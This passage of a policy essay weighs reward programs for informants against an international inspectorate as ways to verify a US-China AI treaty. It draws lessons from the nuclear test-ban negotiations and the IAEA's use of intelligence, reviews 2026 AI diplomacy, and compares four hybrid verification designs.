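Most of the famous cases concern weapons that no longer existed, so they mainly show how officials come to believe false reports. The opposite failure happened earlier, when a real Iraqi nuclear program went undetected. Before the 1991 war, Iraq built secret nuclear sites that the IAEA's inspections were not designed to find. Blix said that the CIA had not known Iraq had undeclared sites and that, as far as he knew, neither had Israel's Mossad. Many Iraqis must have worked at these sites, but whatever any of them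 may have told outsiders was not enough to expose the program.

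## Whether states would accept either arrangement

Iraq accepted Resolution 1441 because the United States was threatening to invade. Nobody could impose an AI agreement on the United States or China that way, so both would have to accept its terms voluntarily. The two kinds of reward would require very different things of them.

| | Treaty-body reward | National reward offered by a rival |
|---|---|---|
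| Changes to the law | Exempt reports to the inspectorate from laws on state secrets, espionage and trade secrets | None, though informants then risk prison |
| Access to staff | Private meetings with inspectors | None |
| Safe exit | Let informants and their families leave, even if they are under travel restrictions | None |
| If the state refuses | The inspectorate loses its safe channel, and the other parties can see why | The offer stands, but anyone who answers it breaks the law |

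A national reward looks far easier to arrange than an international inspectorate, since the target government only has to tolerate it. But a government that won't tolerate it can block advertisements for the reward and arrest people who respond. It can also leave the treaty, or refuse to join, if other members pay its staff to inform on it. A reward that drove China out would destroy the treaty.

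No arms-control treaty appears to have required its parties to accept either kind of reward. Negotiators have argued at length over the related question of whether one state's intelligence may count as evidence against another.

### The test ban and national intelligence

In the 1950s, talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled, partly because the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left verification to their own intelligence services (Johnson 1996, *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*). Underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, remained legal. An AI treaty that relied entirely on national intelligence might similarly have to cover less, for instance by limiting the construction of large data centers but not what existing ones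 compute.

The issue returned when the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and an international network of stations monitors for signs of them, such as earth tremors and airborne radioactivity. Negotiators disagreed over whether a country could also use its national technical means to justify a request for an inspection, and even over what the term covered. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the talks, describes a wide range of positions.

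| Country | Position on national information |
|---|---|
| United States | Any kind could support a request for an inspection |
| China and Pakistan | None should count |
| Russia | Data like the stations' own could count, but not intercepted communications or human intelligence, which Russia called espionage |
| France | It could support a request, but would carry a different weight from the stations' data |
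| South Africa | The treaty organization would evaluate objectively whatever states sent it |
| Israel | States could offer their data to the treaty's data center, which would provide some screening |
| Iran, in early 1996 | Only the stations' data could justify an inspection, but the organization's staff could consider other information |

China and Pakistan both said that false American intelligence had already harmed them. China called national means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and its ambassador, Sha Zukang, accused the United States of appointing itself the world's police. News reports during the talks helped his argument. In the first half of 1996, American media accused China, India, Pakistan and Russia of suspicious activities, reportedly on the word of US intelligence sources, and nobody publicly corroborated the stories. Many nonaligned countries objected more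 generally to legitimizing a method that only a few privileged states could use.

The United States replied that a treaty had to be effectively verifiable and pointed to the Iraqi nuclear program that inspectors had missed before 1991. It also had to consider ratification, which parts of the American intelligence and defense agencies were reportedly threatening to block if the delegation compromised on inspections.

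In June 1996 Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chair, proposed a compromise. His text allowed states to use information from national technical means if they had obtained it in a way "consistent with generally recognised principles of international law", a phrase that negotiators understood to exclude espionage. He also stated for the record that verification would use objective information about the treaty's subject matter and respect states' sovereignty. The compromise gave the United States what it needed, and the main objectors took it as the best deal they were likely to get.

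China also won a concession on voting. The United States, Britain and France had wanted inspections to go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop them, while China wanted two-thirds of the council to approve each one. The final text requires 30 of the 51 members to approve an inspection. A state that makes a "frivolous or abusive" request may have to pay the costs.

The compromise would help a satellite operator more than someone running a reward program. Russia would have classed the engineer's report of a hidden training job as human intelligence, and under Ramaker's formula Washington would have struggled to put it before the council. Washington could use the report privately to decide where to point its satellites, then submit the photographs. This would work for an undeclared data center, but photographs would not show the hidden training job. Treaties that protect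 national technical means from interference do not protect informants, so a state could comply with them and still arrest the engineer.

Nobody knows how well the formula would work in practice, because no state can demand an inspection until the treaty enters into force. The treaty has never done so because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, even though American negotiators had held out for terms they thought senators would accept.

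The talks are nevertheless a useful guide to what states will accept. States came to accept evidence from a powerful rival's satellites, as long as a council on which they might sit controlled what happened next. There was much less support for accepting evidence from spies, and the states that objected most, China and Russia, would matter a great deal to an AI treaty.

### The atomic agency's informants and Iran's complaints

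The International Atomic Energy Agency began using national intelligence after its inspectors failed to detect some 400 tonnes of uranium that Iraq had left out of its accounts. For most of the agency's history, inspectors had checked states' accounts of their own nuclear material. In *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, former agency official Rich Hooper compares this to auditing a company's books. The method could show that the accounts were correct but not that they were complete.

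After the Gulf War, Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, argued that the agency must receive all the relevant information its members held, including sensitive satellite intelligence. According to *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn and Scott, 2000), he was unable to set up a new unit for this, but the United States began to share more information, notably about North Korea. The agency's governing board found Iraq in violation of its obligations in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each state decides whether to accept it.

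The advantage of an international inspectorate is that a neutral body makes the accusation. Blix, Dorn and Scott all think this carries more weight than a finding by a single, usually unfriendly country. Dorn and Scott note that even North Korea kept offering excuses and claiming to comply while it refused inspectors access.

Iran denies that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is neutral, and objects both to the intelligence the agency receives and to what happens to the information it holds. When an IAEA report said that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work at three sites, Iran said "fabricated Israeli intelligence" had influenced the report, according to Ynetnews' *Iran denies IAEA claims of undeclared nuclear activity, blames Israel for ‘sabotage’*. Iran also suggested that someone had planted the suspicious traces.

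The complaint about leaks is more serious. On June 10, 2025, an unnamed Iranian intelligence source claimed that the agency had secretly given Israel Tehran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated (TASS, *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*). Two days later the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. In July, Iran's consul general in Mumbai, Hassan Mohseni Fard, said that agency personnel had supplied addresses that allowed Israel to kill 16 scientists and researchers (Singh 2025, *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*).

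The accusations have continued. Iran promised legal action over a leaked confidential report, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. In September 2026, Iran said that earlier confidentiality breaches at the agency had exposed information that helped saboteurs attack nuclear sites under its inspection (IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026)).

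These claims come from Iranian officials, state media and an anonymous source, and are not good evidence that the agency's staff passed names to Israel. Iran had an interest in discrediting the body that had just found against it, and Israel's intelligence services may well have found the scientists without help. But Iran acted on the accusation. After the war it passed a law that froze inspectors' access to declared sites and the sharing of data until it received security guarantees, and the agency's cameras came down, according to Slavin's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*. The bombing was probably a more important cause than the alleged leaks, but the two are hard to separate, since Iran believed the leaks had made the bombing possible. The sequence was also damaging in itself, because one of Iran's enemies used force within a day of a neutral body's finding.

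An AI inspectorate would be more exposed to this complaint than the atomic agency, because people would be among its main sources. To run private visits, it would need to know who works on the most advanced models, what they do and when they come in. That list would be very useful to foreign recruiters, or to a government planning assassinations. China already restricts the travel of its leading AI staff, and it would surely ask what happened to the list. The inspected state could keep the names itself and give inspectors only job descriptions and code numbers, so that they learned each person's identity only on meeting them. But the state could then more easily leave people off the list or send impostors.

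### What governments said about AI agreements in 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At the White House in September they agreed on a channel for AI safety warnings (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

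BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

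The measures the two governments have announced depend on each telling the other the truth. A warning channel works only if the government with the problem decides to use it, and exchanging testing methods does not let anyone check the results. The announcements do not mention inspections or informants, so the following account of each side's attitude to rewards is inferred from them and from past negotiations.

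**The United States** would probably prefer a national reward to an inspectorate. In the test-ban talks it fought for the right to use its own intelligence, it has the means to collect and check tips, and its president opposes strong regulation. Private interviews at American laboratories would face opposition, since the companies fear the theft of their models and the administration wants to preserve their lead. If the administration decided to seek a treaty, it would need two-thirds of the Senate, and senators would ask whether American agencies could still use everything they knew.

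China sounds friendlier to a neutral body. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that no country could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). But in the test-ban talks, China opposed the use of American intelligence and also fought to make inspections by the neutral body harder to start. It may want an international organization that sets principles and holds meetings, but not one that talks privately to engineers at DeepSeek. The trade-off between monitoring and security would be severe for both countries, but China currently has more restrictive rules on its staff, so it would have to change more to let informants leave safely.

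**States with weak intelligence services** have the clearest interest in an inspectorate. They could not run a credible reward program themselves, and under a purely national system they would learn only what the United States or China chose to share. In the test-ban talks, some of these countries moved from rejecting national intelligence to asking how the treaty organization could use it without losing its independence. They might take the same view of paid informants. They would also worry about being the easiest targets, since a poor country's engineers would accept smaller rewards than a rich country's and its government would be less able to retaliate.

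States' freedom to choose may be limited. According to an August 2026 report, Washington planned to tell members of its AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not also belong to duplicative initiatives. China's foreign ministry replied that countries had the right to choose their partners and that others should respect their digital sovereignty (Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026)). It is unclear whether an inspectorate would count as duplicative. If it did, a small state might have to choose between American technology and a neutral verifier.

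The British government has made the most concrete proposal. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 group of major economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
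- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent checks are the closest any of these statements comes to an inspectorate, but the experts would check companies, and the announcement gives them no power to investigate a government. It also does not mention whistleblowers, though protection for them would fit easily under the guardrail on openness, because staff might report an incident that their company hides. Britain has also offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. That could give states without such expertise a source of technical judgment that is neither American nor Chinese, though China may not regard Britain, a close American ally, as neutral. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan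 needs the support of both the United States and China.

### Designs that combine the two

Neither power seems likely to accept either arrangement in full soon. Four intermediate designs would require less of at least one power.

| Design | Who must consent | What they give up | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| States collect tips and the inspectorate judges them | All parties to the treaty | The collecting states give up the last word on violations, and the others accept evidence from paid informants | A state passes on only the tips that suit it |
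| The inspectorate certifies a tip before a government pays | The paying government and the inspectorate's members | The government gives up control over whom it pays | The accused state keeps inspectors out, so nobody gets paid |
| Each state rewards its own citizens | Each government separately | The power to punish people who expose violations at home | The government is the violator |
| Rivals agree not to recruit each other's AI staff openly | The rival governments | Public advertising, and whatever it deters | Recruitment continues in secret |

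#### States collect and the inspectorate judges

Washington would publish its reward offer, question the engineer who came forward, and send the inspectorate the site, the dates and the number of chips. The inspectorate would decide whether to investigate and announce what it found. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses information from member states, and this arrangement would extend that practice to information obtained through advertised rewards.

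China would get a neutral check on American accusations, and the United States would keep its own sources. But the United States has resisted international judgments of compliance before. When states negotiated the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, American officials insisted that members of its treaty organization should not vote on whether a country was complying, according to Dorn and Scott. The final text lets members review compliance, but the United States maintained that each state still made the final decision for itself. It could take the same position on AI and ignore a finding that cleared China.

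France's idea of weighting evidence by type could make the design easier to accept. Suppose that an AI council had 51 members, like the one in the test-ban treaty. A tip that matched the data center's power readings might need a simple majority of 26 votes to start an inspection, while an informant's word alone might need two-thirds, or 34. A government with an uncorroborated source would have to convince more than its allies, and might have to tell dozens of governments something about the informant, including one friendly with the accused. A charge for baseless requests, as in the test-ban treaty, would give agencies a reason to check their informants before passing on their claims.

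The design does little about China's more basic objection to collecting the information at all. Beijing would still see an American agency paying Chinese engineers to inform, and it could refuse to sign a treaty that treated what they reported as evidence.

#### The inspectorate certifies before a government pays

Here the government would deposit the money when it published its offer. The engineer would report to the inspectorate, directly or through the government. The inspectorate would release the money if it confirmed a violation and the report contained only facts the treaty allowed insiders to disclose.

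Under this arrangement, unlike under the 1955 atomic rewards act, someone other than the payer would decide whether the engineer was owed the money. The deposit would also separate the reward from ordinary spying more clearly than a promise could, because handing over model weights would earn nothing. The government could still buy weights secretly, but not through the program it had advertised.

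The weak point is that certification usually requires an inspection, which the accused government could block. If governments blocked half of the inspections, a $20 million reward that depended on certification would be worth no more to the engineer than a $10 million reward that did not. The parties could agree to treat a refused inspection as confirmation, so that blocking inspectors would hurt the accused government rather than the informant. But a state may have honest reasons to keep people out of a military site, and someone could collect a reward by making a false report about such a site. One proposal in the test-ban talks would have let a state refuse access to sensitive places if it made every reasonable effort to show by other means that no explosion had happened there. An AI treaty could require something similar, such as sealed computing records that a neutral expert could examine.

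China would also have to let a body it belonged to certify American payments to Chinese citizens. If the inspectorate's council worked by consensus, China could stop the program before it started, but under majority voting it could only protest or leave.

#### Each state rewards its own citizens

This is Szilard's plan applied to the United States and China. Either state could begin without waiting for the other, but a treaty could require both to do it and to send confirmed reports to the inspectorate.

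A national bounty is probably the easiest of the four to accept. It involves no foreign money, so it fits China's insistence on sovereignty, and the United States already pays whistleblowers in financial cases. It would also help the two powers carry out what they have already agreed. Washington can't warn Beijing about a dangerous incident that an American company has hidden, and a reward would make Washington more likely to find out.

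National bounties would probably expose far fewer violations by governments than by companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies acting without their government's knowledge commit 70% of violations and governments commit the other 30%, and that bounties expose 60% of the companies' violations but only 5% of the governments'. About 44% of all violations would come to light. Governments would be responsible for about half of those that stayed hidden, and the governments' hidden violations would probably be the largest and the hardest to stop.

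A rival would therefore give limited weight to a clean record under this system. It could check whether the law existed, whether courts applied it and whether anyone had been paid, but not whether the government had quietly warned its staff not to apply. An inspectorate that could meet staff privately would help, but it would need the same access that makes the treaty-body reward hard for states to accept.

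#### No open recruitment of AI staff

The United States and China could instead promise not to advertise for each other's AI insiders. The CIA would have to exclude AI staff from appeals like the one it made in February 2026 to people working in advanced technology, and China would have to shut down the fake consulting firms that American officials attribute to its intelligence services. They would not have to promise to stop spying, since neither would keep that promise or trust the other to keep it.

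A ban on public offers is unusually easy for anyone to check, because an advertisement has to be seen to work. Recruitment through fake consulting firms is harder to check, because their owners deny any link to a government. The two sides would also have to define recruitment. American companies hire Chinese researchers, and Chinese talent programs invite scientists home from the United States. If the ban covered ordinary jobs, both countries would lose skilled people, but exempting those jobs would allow the same offers under another name.

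The larger drawback is the loss of deterrence, especially at undeclared data centers, where a published reward could tempt any electrician on the site to report. The promise would make most sense as part of a bargain that let staff on both sides lawfully report to the inspectorate. If the ban came first, a government that disliked outside reporting would have what it wanted and little reason to deliver the rest, so the treaty should bring the ban into force only when inspectors have begun meeting staff in both countries.
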